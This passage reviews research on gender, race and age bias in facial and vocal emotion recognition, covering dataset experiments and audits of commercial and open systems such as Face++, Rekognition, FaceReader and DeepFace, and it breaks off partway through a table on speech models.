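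A larger experiment did not find the same safe range. In *Less can be more*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024) built training sets of about 117,000 photographs from AffectNet, and even small skews within a label affected the results. The researchers suggest that the larger dataset may be the reason. But they had also switched to a different network, already trained on general photographs, so comparing the two experiments cannot show whether dataset size caused the difference.

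Their main aim was to compare the two kinds of bias. In one training set they replaced all the women, under every label, with men. Averaged over the seven labels, the network's recall was only 6 points lower for women than for men, although the gap for "angry" was 24 points. In another they replaced only the women labelled "angry", and the gap for that label was 44 points. The first change removed about 58,700 photographs of women and the second about 3,500, so the much smaller change harmed recognition of women's anger more.

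The likely explanation is that men and women make similar expressions. A network trained only on men can still recognise many women's scowls, because nothing in its training data connects gender with emotion. If women appear under every label except "angry", gender helps predict the label, and the network can match more training labels by never labelling a woman angry.

The effect was strongest for "neutral", where the gap reached 69 points against women when the training set had no neutral women and 76 points against men when it had no neutral men. Removing one gender from "happy" or "neutral" also changed the gaps for other emotions by up to 20 points, probably because the network put the missing group's faces under the remaining labels.

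Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, extended the method to race and trained 198 models. They varied the share of women in one series of datasets and the share of White people among five racial groups in another. They compared the bias in each dataset with seven measures of bias in the resulting model. Across all the models, stereotypical bias in the dataset had rank correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the model measures, where 1 means that the two always rise together. The correlations for representational bias were close to zero.

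Under-representation can still do harm. Among the models trained on datasets with representational bias alone, one measure of unequal recall followed the imbalance closely, with a correlation of 0.83. The larger effect of stereotypical bias had hidden this correlation in the full set of models. The models also responded less to changes in the racial makeup of the training data than to changes in its gender makeup, but the racial training sets had only about 15,000 photographs, and the models trained on them made more errors to begin with.

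Skewing "angry" and "sad" in opposite directions generally biased the models more than skewing "happy" alone, even though the "happy" skew scored worse on the dataset measures. A developer therefore cannot rely on one summary figure for a dataset to predict how biased a model will be. Skewed data also made the models less accurate as well as less fair. In the gender experiments, error rates rose by up to 5% when women were missing from a label. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues see this as a challenge to the common belief that making a model fairer must make it less accurate.

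This last result depends on the test set, which was much less skewed than the training sets. On test photographs with the same skew as the training data, guessing emotion from gender would have improved the score. AffectNet's labels also contain annotation bias, so some of the answers these experiments count as correct may simply match that bias.

### When a model exaggerates an association

A model can reproduce, weaken or exaggerate the associations in its training labels. Researchers call the exaggeration "bias amplification."

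Suppose that half of the angry faces in each group have an unmistakable scowl. The other half have slightly lowered brows, and so do a tenth of the neutral faces. The photographs with slightly lowered brows are then as follows:

| Faces with slightly lowered brows | Labelled angry | Labelled neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 75 | 50 |
| Women | 25 | 50 |

A network that cannot separate these faces by expression can still use gender. Its best guess is "angry" for a man, which is right 60% of the time, and "neutral" for a woman, which is right 67% of the time. These guesses match 125 of the 200 labels. If the network ignored gender, it would match only 100, so training pushes it towards using gender.

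Assuming that it gets all the other faces right, this network calls 200 men and 25 women angry over the whole dataset. Women make up 25% of the faces labelled angry but only 11% of those the network calls angry. Ducher's Z for men and anger rises from 0.5 in the labels to 0.78 in the outputs. The network misses half of the angry women and none of the angry men, but it wrongly calls 5.9% of the other men angry and none of the other women.

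The exaggeration comes from reporting only the most likely emotion. If 60% of the men with ambiguous faces are labeled angry, the network calls all of them angry. If the network reported scores instead, it could give the ambiguous faces an anger score of 0.6 for men and 0.33 for women. The anger scores across the dataset would then total 150 for men and 50 for women, the same as in the labels, so the association between men and anger would remain but would not be exaggerated. The exaggeration would return if a customer flagged every score above 0.5 as angry.

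Gender helps the network only when expressions are ambiguous. Experiments in the appendix to *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* fit this account. With balanced data, the network recognised most happy faces but only about 40% of angry ones. Its recall for happy women stayed above 85% as long as women made up more than about a tenth of the happy training faces, and fell below 40% when there were none. Recall for angry women changed across the whole range of proportions.

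Unequal recall alone does not show that a model has exaggerated the imbalance in its training data. In the FER+ experiment, the network trained without any angry women still identified 52% of the angry women in the test set, so its predictions tied anger to gender less strongly than its training data did. To detect exaggeration, an auditor has to test the model on faces with the same demographic mix as the training set and compare its outputs with the labels, which none of these experiments did.

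### Faces in LAION-5B

The experiments used datasets made for emotion recognition. Many current models learn from far larger sets of captioned web images, such as LAION-5B, which contains billions of them and has been used to train image generators. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) measured how gender, age, race and apparent emotion are associated in that dataset.

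They drew about a million links from the collection. Fewer than half still led to the original image, and a face detector found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. The programs FairFace and DeepFace estimated demographics, and a third, Emo-AffectNet, assigned an expression to each face.

FairFace classified 57% to 61% of the faces as men's, and DeepFace more than 70%. Men were over-represented among the angry faces, with a Z of 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.43). If men are about 59% of the collection, roughly three quarters of the faces that Emo-AffectNet labeled angry were men's. Women were over-represented among the happy faces, but less strongly, with a Z of 0.19 (0.18 to 0.20). The associations between race and emotion were weaker and depended on which program estimated race.

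The narrow intervals account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by Emo-AffectNet, which matched the label for 66.4% of the faces in AffectNet's test set. Emo-AffectNet learned from existing emotion datasets, so it may have picked up the annotators' habit of reading anger in men, and some of the measured association could come from the model itself. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that separating that part from the rest would take human labels or people's descriptions of themselves.

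The result also does not directly predict how any model will behave. LAION-5B has captions instead of emotion labels, and a photograph of a scowling man teaches a model little about the word "angry" if the caption only gives his name. The study did not measure how often captions mention emotions, and it did not train a model. The study cautions that imbalance in a dataset does not translate simply into bias in a model, but suggests that the effect may be greater in image generators than in emotion classifiers.

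The study suggests that a very large dataset is not necessarily demographically balanced. The English and multilingual parts of LAION-5B had very similar demographic profiles, and the link between men and anger resembles the one in much smaller emotion datasets. Developers who build an emotion classifier on a model trained with such data should test the classifier for that link.

### Appearance mistaken for expression

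A model can be biased even when every group is equally common under every label, because people's faces differ at rest. In a single photograph, a naturally low brow can look the same as a lowered one. A network that has learned to associate low brows with anger will tend to give a person with a naturally low brow a higher anger score than someone else, even when neither is making an expression.

*Facial Resemblance to Emotions* (Zebrowitz, Kikuchi and Fellous, 2010) analyzed neutral faces with a network trained to detect emotions from facial measurements. Men's faces resembled anger more than women's did, and women's resembled surprise more. White faces resembled anger more than Black or Korean faces did, while Black faces resembled happiness and surprise more than White faces did.

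The racial result contradicts the stereotype of the angry Black man. On this evidence, a network that learned only from the shape of the face would give neutral White faces the higher anger scores, but training on labels from annotators who see anger more readily in Black faces would push the scores the other way. For gender, face shape and annotator bias would both push towards higher anger scores for men. This may be one reason why the evidence is more consistent on gender than on race, where even human observers disagree.

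In a second study, Zebrowitz and colleagues found that a neutral face's resemblance to an emotional expression also influenced impressions of the person's traits, even after they controlled for attractiveness and how babyish the face looked. Racial differences in this resemblance contributed to White participants' stereotypes of Black and Asian people. The same does not seem to be true of age and gender stereotypes. *Age and Gender Differences in Facial Attractiveness, but Not Emotion Resemblance* traced part of these stereotypes to attractiveness but found no contribution from resemblance to emotions.

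A neutral face can resemble different emotions depending on which features a model measures. *The Expressive Triad* describes machine-learning models that compared neutral faces with emotional ones on structure, colour and texture. In both structure and texture, men's faces were closer to anger and women's to fear. Women's faces were slightly closer to happiness in structure, but men's were closer in colour, in texture and in all three combined. An emotion classifier that relies on facial landmarks could therefore have the opposite gender bias for happiness from one that relies on pixels, even on the same neutral photographs.

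Signs of aging may also cause errors. Lines between the eyebrows can make a resting brow look lowered, and folds beside the mouth can hide small lip movements. Pahl and colleagues tested NISL2020, a network that came second in a 2020 competition for detecting action units. Its F1 score, averaged over three action units, was 0.600 for people aged 25 to 34 and 0.296 for those aged 45 to 54. For the brow lowerer alone, it fell from 0.301 to 0.116.

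Pahl and colleagues suggest that wrinkles have a large influence, but they did not test wrinkles separately, and there are other explanations. About 89% of the frames in NISL2020's action-unit training data showed people aged 15 to 34, so the network trained on few images of older faces. The test included only nine people aged 45 to 54, and the dataset with the most older people had poor-quality images. F1 scores also do not distinguish false detections of lowered brows from missed ones. Still, developers should not take the weak effect of removing one gender from a dataset as evidence that age imbalance has little effect. A network can apply what it learned from men's faces to women's because their expressions look similar, but expressions may look less alike on smooth and wrinkled faces.

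When the camera or the lighting leaves dark skin underexposed, the image has little contrast around the brows, eyes and cheeks, whose movements a network uses to classify expressions. A fold in the skin may appear only as a shadow, and a network could in principle mistake a shadow for an expression. Pahl and colleagues measured a failure at an earlier step, face detection. NISL2020 relies on the detector MTCNN, which found a face in only 48.8% of the frames that showed African-American people, compared with 95.1% for everyone else.

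Most of the missed faces came from BP4D, a dataset with soft light and a dark blue background. There, MTCNN found a face in 20% of the frames of African-American women and 7% of those of African-American men, but in more than 98% of the frames of other groups. In a dataset with better light and a bright background, it found 85.8% of African-American faces and 93.8% of Euro-American ones. This difference suggests that the combination of skin tone, light and background caused most of the failures, although the two datasets also showed different people.

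Scoring only the faces that the detector finds hides most of these failures. On those faces, NISL2020's average F1 was 0.541 for African-American people and 0.573 for Euro-Americans. When Pahl and colleagues counted every missed face as an error, the figures fell to 0.184 and 0.519. They also tried increasing the contrast of the images with software, but the detector still missed too many faces.

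## Audits of face systems

Companies that sell face systems rarely publish their training data or their networks, so outsiders usually have to test the finished product. They send it photographs, record the scores it returns and compare them between groups. Such a black-box audit can show that a product treats groups differently, but not why.

### From gender to emotion

The best-known audit of face systems, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested how often three commercial services mistook women for men or men for women. It did not test emotion recognition. The audit used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three annotators labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini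 and Gebru used skin type rather than race because skin tone varies widely within racial categories and the categories differ between countries.

The services misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Older test sets would have hidden much of this gap, because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of a test set, a 34.7% error rate among them adds less than 2 percentage points to the overall error rate.

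Buolamwini and Gebru could check each output against the politician's name, title and appearance, but auditors of emotion recognition have no record of what the person in a photograph felt. Some therefore match photographs from two groups so that the expressions are as similar as possible, then measure differences in the scores. This method doesn't require emotion labels, but imperfect matching can create a difference or hide one. Other auditors use labelled photographs and calculate each group's error rate from how often the system disagrees with the labels. Most of these photographs show posed expressions.

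### Smiling basketball players

The most widely cited audit of emotion scores is *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), by the information systems researcher Lauren Rhue. She compared two commercial services, Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii and Microsoft's Face API, on 400 official portraits of players in the NBA, the American basketball league, from the 2016–17 season. The portraits are a matched sample because the players are all men, are similar in age, build and clothing, and look straight at the camera.

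In an article for The Conversation, Rhue gives the example of Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is White. Both men are smiling, and Face++ gave them almost the same smile score.

| Score | Collison | Hayward |
|---|---|---|
| Face++: smile (out of 100) | 48.7 | 48.1 |
| Face++: happy | 39.2% | 59.7% |
| Face++: angry | 27% | 0.13% |
| Microsoft: happy | 93% | 98% |
| Microsoft: contempt | a small amount | none |

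Collison's anger score is about 200 times Hayward's, so this pair is an extreme case. Across all the portraits, Face++ scored Black players about twice as high for anger as White players, and Microsoft scored them about three times as high for contempt.

A ratio does not show how large the scores are, since a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 20% to 40% are both doublings. The size of a score matters more than the ratio to a customer who flags high scores, because Collison's 27% would exceed a threshold of 25% but not a threshold of 50%.

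Black players might simply have smiled less in their portraits, which would raise their average anger score without any bias. To rule this out, Rhue used coarsened exact matching. This method sorts the players into bins by how much they smile and compares Black players only with White players in the same bin. In its simplest form, it calculates

matched gap = Σ share of players in the bin × (average anger score of Black players in the bin − average anger score of White players in the bin)

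where the sum runs over all the bins. Both services still gave Black players higher scores for negative emotions after matching, but in different ways. With Face++, the gap in anger appeared at every level of smiling. With Microsoft, the gap in contempt appeared when the expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened.

Part of this difference arises because Face++ has no category for contempt, so it could not have returned the result that Microsoft's service did. The Microsoft pattern also resembles what a network would produce if it used group membership only when the expression was unclear. The Face++ pattern looks more like a constant added to the anger score. Both interpretations are guesses, because Rhue saw only the networks' outputs.

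The shape of the players' faces is an unlikely cause, because Zebrowitz and colleagues found that neutral White faces resembled angry expressions more than neutral Black faces did. *Angry White Faces* (Adams, Albohn and colleagues, 2022) cites other machine-learning work with the same result. Biased labels or skewed training images would fit Rhue's finding better, but Rhue did not test either explanation.

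### How good was the match?

Rhue matched players on a smile score that the software itself produced. If the software underrates smiles on Black faces, a Black player with a smile score of 48 would be smiling more broadly than a White player with the same score, so the gap for equal smiles would be larger than the one Rhue measured. If the software overrates Black players' smiles, the Black player would be smiling less, and part of the gap would reflect a real difference in expression.

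*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested smile detection on photographs of 80 celebrities, divided equally among darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, with ten smiling and ten non-smiling images of each person. In October 2019, Microsoft's service classified 79.9% of the images correctly, and Amazon's Rekognition 94.2%. Both were slightly more accurate on darker-skinned people, by 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points respectively.

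That is almost no difference, but the test did not include Face++. It also measured only whether a person was smiling, whereas Rhue needed to know how much. Two groups can also have equal accuracy but opposite errors, for example if a service misses smiles in one group and reports smiles that are not there in the other. The gaps by gender were larger. Microsoft was 4.5 points less accurate on men than on women, and Amazon was 9 points less.

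Even a perfectly accurate smile score would measure only part of an expression. Two players with the same smile can hold their brows differently, and lowered brows raise anger scores. An auditor could match the 400 portraits on every action unit, but few would then have a close match.

The sample is also limited to professional athletes in well-lit portraits, with no women or older people. Rhue compared only Black and White players, so the audit does not cover other groups and cannot separate the effect of skin tone from that of other features. The audit is good evidence that two products in 2018 scored similar smiles differently by race, but it does not establish how often either product would wrongly label a Black person as angry on a video call.

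### Age

In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, Kim, Bryant and colleagues (2021) tested Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft's service and a product from a smaller vendor, Sighthound, on labelled photographs of adults in three age groups. The photographs came from FACES, a collection in which 171 adults each pose anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral face. The young adults are aged 19 to 31, the middle-aged 39 to 55 and the older 69 to 80.

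Kim and colleagues tested four systems in 2019 and tested the updated products a year later. For each image, they took the highest-scoring emotion as the system's answer. All four systems were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older adults, and none exceeded an average accuracy of 68% on the older group. The share of answers that were correct was also lowest for older adults. The researchers also split the results by gender and found that gender did not explain the gap between young and older adults.

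Human judges had identified the emotions in the final set of photographs with at least 95% accuracy. The older faces therefore contained enough information for people to recognise the intended emotion, but the software did not use it.

Other audits also found lower accuracy on older faces. Two products in a 2023 comparison, described below, were 15 and 19 points less accurate on them than on young faces. Pahl and colleagues, who found the sharp drop for older people in NISL2020, also tested a second open model. Across the two models, age produced the strongest bias, the gender gap was slight, and the effect of ethnicity changed direction between them.

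Age bias is the most consistent finding in these audits. It has attracted less attention than racial bias, perhaps because there is no equivalent of the racial stereotype about anger. But a system that misreads older people would be a poor choice for monitoring pain or distress in a care home.

### Western and East Asian faces

Li, Yeh and Huang (2023), in *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, tested FaceReader, a commercial program from Noldus, and DeepFace, which is free and open source. Psychologists often use both in research. Measurement invariance means that an instrument gives the same reading for the same thing in every group.

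The photographs came from two Western collections, KDEF and the Radboud Faces Database, and two Taiwanese ones. In all four, people posed emotions in a well-lit room against a plain background. Li and colleagues kept only photographs where at least 90% of human raters agreed on the emotion, so any gap is less likely to be due to one group posing more clearly than the other. Too few faces showing fear or disgust met this standard, so the main comparison covers four emotions.

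| Emotion | FaceReader, Western | FaceReader, East Asian | DeepFace, Western | DeepFace, East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 100% | 95.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Surprised | 100% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 65.2% |
| Angry | 98.2% | 64.7% | 85.7% | 61.8% |
| Sad | 100% | 58.7% | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| All images | 99.6% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 76.5% |

Both programs were about 10.6 points less accurate on the East Asian faces than on the Western faces. FaceReader was less accurate on the East Asian faces even though Li and colleagues analyzed them with a model that Noldus supplies for East Asian people, and used the general model only for the Western faces. A product can therefore have a special setting for a group and still be less accurate for that group.

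The totals understate the gap because 58% of the East Asian photographs showed happiness, the easiest emotion to recognize, compared with 41% of the Western ones. If each of the four emotions counts equally, FaceReader's average accuracy is 99.6% for Western faces and 78.0% for East Asian ones, a gap of more than 21 points. DeepFace's gap rises to about 17 points.

Age seems to account for roughly a quarter to a third of the overall accuracy gap between Western and East Asian faces. Only the Taiwanese collections include older adults, and both programs were less accurate on older faces. FaceReader was right about 91.8% of the young East Asian faces and 77.3% of the older ones, while DeepFace was right about 79.9% and 61.0%. When only the young East Asian faces are compared with the Western faces, the gap falls to about 8 points for FaceReader and 7 for DeepFace.

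The figures for anger and sadness are based on small samples. The East Asian sets contained only 34 angry faces, and FaceReader recognised 89.5% of the 19 in one collection but 33.3% of the 15 in the second. Two collections from the same country should not differ this much if race were the only influence. Two thirds of the people in the second collection were older adults, which may be one reason for the difference.

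Li and colleagues measured how often the programs missed an emotion, but not how often the programs labeled a face angry when it was not. A program that often misses anger in East Asian faces may rarely label calm East Asian people as angry.

Neither program showed a gap between men and women. But nearly all human raters could read these photographs, so the test left out the ambiguous expressions on which a gender gap is most likely to appear.

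### Politicians' speeches

People filmed for an interview or a security check do not hold a posed expression for the camera. *Comparing the Performance of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems on Real-Life Videos* (Ahmad, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used more natural footage to test three commercial systems: Microsoft's service, Affectiva's AFFDEX and Emotient's FACET. The 45 videos showed politicians from around the world, aged 40 to 78, whose expressions during a speech are partly posed and partly spontaneous.

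The three systems gave similar results for joy but differed on anger, so a customer's choice of vendor could change whether a speaker appears angry. Agreement on joy does not prove that the systems were right, since all three could have learned to treat a politician's professional smile as joy. Their results also varied with the politician's gender, age and race.

The videos contain 219,150 frames, but the effective sample is much smaller because a speaker's expression changes little between frames at 25 frames a second. The strength of a comparison between groups depends mostly on the number of people. When the 45 videos are divided by gender, age and nationality, each combination contains only a few, so differences between individual speaking styles can look like differences between groups.

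### Dark, tilted and partly hidden faces

Poor images can create unequal errors even when a system is equally accurate for every group on good ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of image quality in *Benchmarking Commercial Emotion-Detection Systems using Realistic Distortions of Facial Image Datasets*. They ran 838 posed photographs through Rekognition, Face++, Affectiva and services from Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu. They then altered the photographs in controlled ways, for example by rotating, darkening or blurring them, and repeated the test on the 21,788 resulting images.

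On the original photographs, accuracy ranged from 67.0% for Affectiva to 95.8% for Baidu. Human judges in earlier studies reached 82% to 85% on similar photographs. Several products had difficulty with anger. Face++ and Microsoft each recognised only 48.4% of the posed angry faces and usually labelled the others neutral. Face++ also gave Collison a substantial anger score although he was smiling.

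The table shows the results after Yang and colleagues reduced the brightness by 75%. The last column divides the share of correct classifications by the share of faces detected.

| Service | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, darkened | Faces detected, darkened | Right when a face was detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 86.8% | 30.6% | 94.9% | 32% |
| Baidu | 95.8% | 36.5% | 69.2% | 53% |
| Face++ | 81.5% | 24.2% | 77.0% | 31% |
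| Microsoft | 84.7% | 9.7% | 14.8% | 66% |
| Affectiva | 67.0% | 12.8% | 29.5% | 43% |

Microsoft had the lowest accuracy in the dark, mostly because it found no face and returned no emotion. Amazon found nearly every face and was wrong about two thirds of them. An empty result alerts the customer to a problem, whereas a wrong emotion looks the same as a correct one. Microsoft would rank first on these images if an audit left out undetected faces, and last if it counted them as errors.

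Yang and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, so their results are not evidence of bias, but they show that all five services would make more errors on a group whose photographs are darker on average. This could happen to people with dark skin because manufacturers set default camera exposure for lighter skin, as Buolamwini and Gebru point out. Darkening a whole photograph only roughly imitates that problem, since it also darkens the background and changes the contrast.

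When the image was tilted 45 degrees, Amazon, Baidu and Face++ lost almost no accuracy, while Microsoft detected only about 5% of the faces. Affectiva detected none at 30 degrees. A person whose head tilts because of a neck or muscle condition might receive scores from one product and nothing from another, although no audit described here recruited disabled people to test this. Amazon, Baidu, Face++ and Microsoft also lost more accuracy when the frame cut off the lower part of the face, which a scarf or medical mask would also hide, than when it cut off the upper part. Affectiva failed on most partial faces.

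### Smiling faces with negative verdicts

Open models allow a much larger audit because researchers can run them on any number of photographs. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined both the data and the models trained on it. They sampled 381 photographs from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, the web collections where Chen and Joo found gender bias in the labels. Both collections are supposed to show natural expressions, but Khan and Stinson judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed.

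Khan and Stinson's signs of posing included a smile without raised cheeks, a recognisable actor in a film scene, and a plain studio background. Some of these signs are weak, since a person can also smile sincerely in front of a plain background, but high accuracy on these datasets may partly reflect skill at reading posed faces. Only 4% of the sampled photographs, or about 30, showed people with the darkest skin tones, which was too few to test whether the labels were biased against this group.

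They then took two open models, one trained on each dataset, and ran them on FairFace, a collection of about 108,000 photographs. FairFace includes annotators' judgements of each person's race, which Khan and Stinson call observed race. They sampled up to 50 faces for each combination of race and predicted emotion, and recorded whether each person was smiling or neutral. The table covers faces that the models labelled with a negative emotion: anger, sadness, disgust or contempt.

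| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral | Any other expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the first two. For smiling faces, every group except Latino and Middle Eastern people differed statistically significantly from White people. For neutral faces, all six groups did, including Middle Eastern people at 51.4%.

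The 95% confidence interval for the 9.6-point gap in smiling is about 3 to 16 points, based on samples of 361 Black and 401 White faces. This assumes that all the sampled faces had received a negative verdict, which fits the test statistics Khan and Stinson report.

### Could more smiling explain the gap?

These percentages start from the verdict and look back at the expression. A smiling person wants to know the reverse: how likely the model is to label a smile negative. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

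P(smiling | negative verdict) = P(negative verdict | smiling) × P(smiling) ÷ P(negative verdict)

A group can therefore have a higher figure on the left simply because more of its members smile in their photographs. Suppose a model treats two groups identically, giving a negative verdict to 4% of smiling faces and 24% of all other faces. Each group has 1,000 photographs, but people in group B smile more often.

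| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 650 | 750 |
| Smiling faces with a negative verdict | 26 | 30 |
| Other faces with a negative verdict | 84 | 60 |
| Smiling faces as a share of negative verdicts | 23.6% | 33.3% |

The last row closely matches the published figures for White and Black people, although this model has no bias. A 10-point difference in how often people smile is enough to produce this result. Khan and Stinson note that most people in FairFace are smiling, but do not compare smiling rates by race. They also sampled a fixed number of faces for each predicted emotion, so their sample cannot show how often each group received a negative emotion label.

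The results for neutral faces make this explanation less convincing. If Black people merely smiled more often, fewer of their photographs would be neutral, and neutral faces should make up a smaller share of their negative verdicts. That share was in fact higher, at 51.2% for Black people and 32.7% for White people. An unbiased model could produce both results only if smiling and neutral faces, relative to faces with other expressions, were about four times as common among the photographs of Black people as among those of White people. That could happen if, say, the collection contained many more pictures of frowning White people, but the imbalance would have to be very large.

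A different kind of bias could also produce these figures. If the models often fail to recognise real scowls on Black faces, they will label fewer scowling Black people as negative, and smiling and neutral faces will make up a larger share of the Black faces labelled negative. The definition of a smile also required parted lips, so a closed-mouth smile would count as some other expression, and groups may differ in how often they smile that way.

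An auditor could settle most of this by drawing random photographs from each group before running the model, recording who is smiling, and counting how many of those people the model labels negative. This would measure the error rate directly, so differences between groups in how often people smile would not affect the result. Until someone does this, the study is suggestive evidence of racial bias in the two models, and its percentages should not be read as error rates.

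### Products still on sale

Much of the evidence, including the audits by Rhue, Kim, Ahmad and Yang and their colleagues, covers Microsoft's emotion detection feature, which no longer exists. Microsoft decided to drop it in June 2022, as Smith Brain Trust's *Is Race a Factor in Facial Recognition Tech?* (2022) reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclose about them, still lists Rhue's 2018 audit as an incident involving Microsoft. It classes the impact under "capability", which fits because the audit measured scores and did not follow anyone who lost a job or was stopped by a guard.

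Amazon still returns emotion scores through Rekognition. Affectiva's technology is also sold as a service for developers, according to iMotions' *Affectiva Facial Coding API*, and as a tool for testing advertisements and films. Affectiva advertises the testing tool as covering nine emotions and says its 12 million face videos let it account for many cultures and face types. A varied training set is useful, but a buyer would need error rates for each group to know whether the system works equally well for them. DeepFace is also still used, including in the 2026 study of LAION-5B.

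None of the audits described here tested the 2026 version of a commercial product. The age audit last tested Rekognition in 2020, and vendors have had years to change their networks since then. Outside auditors face practical and contractual barriers to repeating a test. These audits therefore can't establish whether the old gaps remain.

Companies seem to fix the faults that public audits have measured, so an improvement in one feature is little evidence of improvement in another. Raji and colleagues found that by October 2019, the largest gap in gender classification between the four groups of celebrities was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 points for Amazon, both of which had faced public audits of that task. The gap was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which had not. On age estimation, which no earlier audit had publicised, Microsoft and Amazon still had gaps of about 29 points.

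The table summarises the audits. Only the first did not test emotion or expression.

| Audit | Year | Systems | Design | Main finding | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buolamwini and Gebru | 2018 | Three commercial services | 1,270 politicians' portraits, labelled by gender and skin type | Error up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men | Tests gender classification only |
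| Rhue | 2018 | Face++, Microsoft | 400 basketball portraits, matched on smile | Anger about twice as high (Face++) and contempt three times as high (Microsoft) for Black players | Male athletes; two racial groups; smile score from software |
| Raji and colleagues | 2020 | Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai | 80 celebrities, smiling and not smiling | Smile detection differs by less than 1 point between skin-tone groups | Yes-or-no smiles; no emotion scores |
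| Yang and colleagues | About 2020 | Amazon, Baidu, Face++, Microsoft, Affectiva | 838 posed images, then damaged versions | Accuracy of 67.0% to 95.8% falls to 9.7% to 36.5% in very dark images | No comparison of groups |
| Kim and colleagues | 2021 | Amazon, Face++, Microsoft, Sighthound | 171 adults posing six expressions | All least accurate on older adults, at 68% or below | Posed expressions |
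| Ahmad and colleagues | 2021 | Microsoft, AFFDEX, FACET | 45 videos of politicians | Systems agree on joy and differ on anger | Few people in each group |
| Pahl and colleagues | 2022 | Two open models | Labelled video of facial movements | Age gap largest; ethnicity gap changes direction | Annotators estimated many ages and ethnicities |
| Li and colleagues | 2023 | FaceReader, DeepFace | Posed Western and East Asian faces | About 10.6 points less accurate on East Asian faces; no gender gap | Few angry and sad faces; older adults only in the East Asian sets |
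| Khan and Stinson | 2025 | Two open models | Expressions of FairFace faces given negative verdicts | 23.4% of White, 33% of Black and 35.6% of East Asian faces were smiling | Rates of smiling by group unknown |

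## How voice models err across gender, age, accent and language

A person's resting face can look angry, and their usual voice can sound angry. The problem is harder with voices because nearly every property of sound that changes with emotion also differs between speakers.

### When a usual voice sounds like a mood

| Property | How emotion tends to change it | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
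| Pitch | Higher in anger, fear and joy, lower in sadness | Sex, age, language, habit |
| Loudness | Louder in anger and joy | Hearing loss, distance from the microphone |
| Speaking rate | Faster in excitement, slower in sadness | Age, fluency, speech disorders |
| Voice quality | Harsher in anger, often breathier in sadness | Age, illness, smoking, dialect |

*Gender and racial bias issues in a commercial “tone of voice” analysis* (Holliday and Reed, 2025) lists 37 acoustic measures that software can take of a voice, including cepstral peak prominence, which indicates roughness, and the harmonic-to-noise ratio, which indicates breathiness. Listeners also use such cues to judge who is speaking. On the podcast Across Acoustics, the linguist Nicole Holliday described her work on how people infer a speaker's race, age and gender from very small variations in pitch.

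Suppose a simple program treats any pitch above 180 hertz as a sign of anger. Speaker A usually talks at 120 hertz and rises to 170 when angry. Speaker B usually talks at 210 hertz and rises to 290 when angry. The program always labels B angry and never labels A angry. No single threshold would work for both speakers, because B's calm voice is higher than A's angry one.

The usual remedy is to normalise by speaker, which means comparing each recording with the same person's ordinary speech:

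normalised pitch = (pitch − speaker's usual pitch) ÷ speaker's usual variation in pitch

If speaker A's pitch usually varies by 20 hertz and speaker B's by 35, a threshold of 1.5 on the normalised scale separates calm from angry speech for both.

| Recording | Pitch | Above 180 hertz? | Normalised pitch | Above 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, calm | 120 | No | 0 | No |
| A, angry | 170 | No | 2.5 | Yes |
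| B, calm | 210 | Yes | 0 | No |
| B, angry | 290 | Yes | 2.3 | Yes |

This works only if the software already has recordings of the person in an ordinary mood. If A phones a company for the first time and is angry throughout the call, the software will take 170 hertz as A's usual pitch and score the anger as zero.

Newer networks, which do not apply a fixed threshold to pitch, may learn from other cues in a recording that a speaker is probably a woman and adjust for a higher pitch. This helps when men and women express the same emotions in the training recordings. If their emotions differ, the network can use the speaker's sex as a shortcut for predicting the emotion label, as face models do. *CO-VADA* (2025) proposes weakening such shortcuts by training on emotional recordings converted into other speakers' voices.

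The way speech is recorded and processed can also add unequal errors. Lin and colleagues report that the codecs that compress telephone calls degrade women's speech more than men's. They also point out that software for splitting a conversation into turns is built around the pauses of typical adult speech, so it may cut off a person who pauses mid-sentence for cognitive reasons. Any emotion score would then be based on only part of what that person said.

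### Gender gaps by emotion

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Emo-bias*, trained 96 emotion classifiers to find out where gender gaps come from. They combined each of 15 pretrained speech models, and one traditional set of spectral features, with each of six collections of labelled speech. The layers they added on top had the same design every time, so a difference between two classifiers had to come from the pretrained model or from the recordings. For each emotion, they calculated

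gender gap = F1 for women − F1 for men

The table gives approximate gaps, in percentage points, for the better-performing classifiers on five of the collections. A positive figure means the classifiers did better on women.

| Collection | Speech | Neutral | Happy | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIIC-Podcast | Mandarin podcasts | −25 | +29 | +1 |
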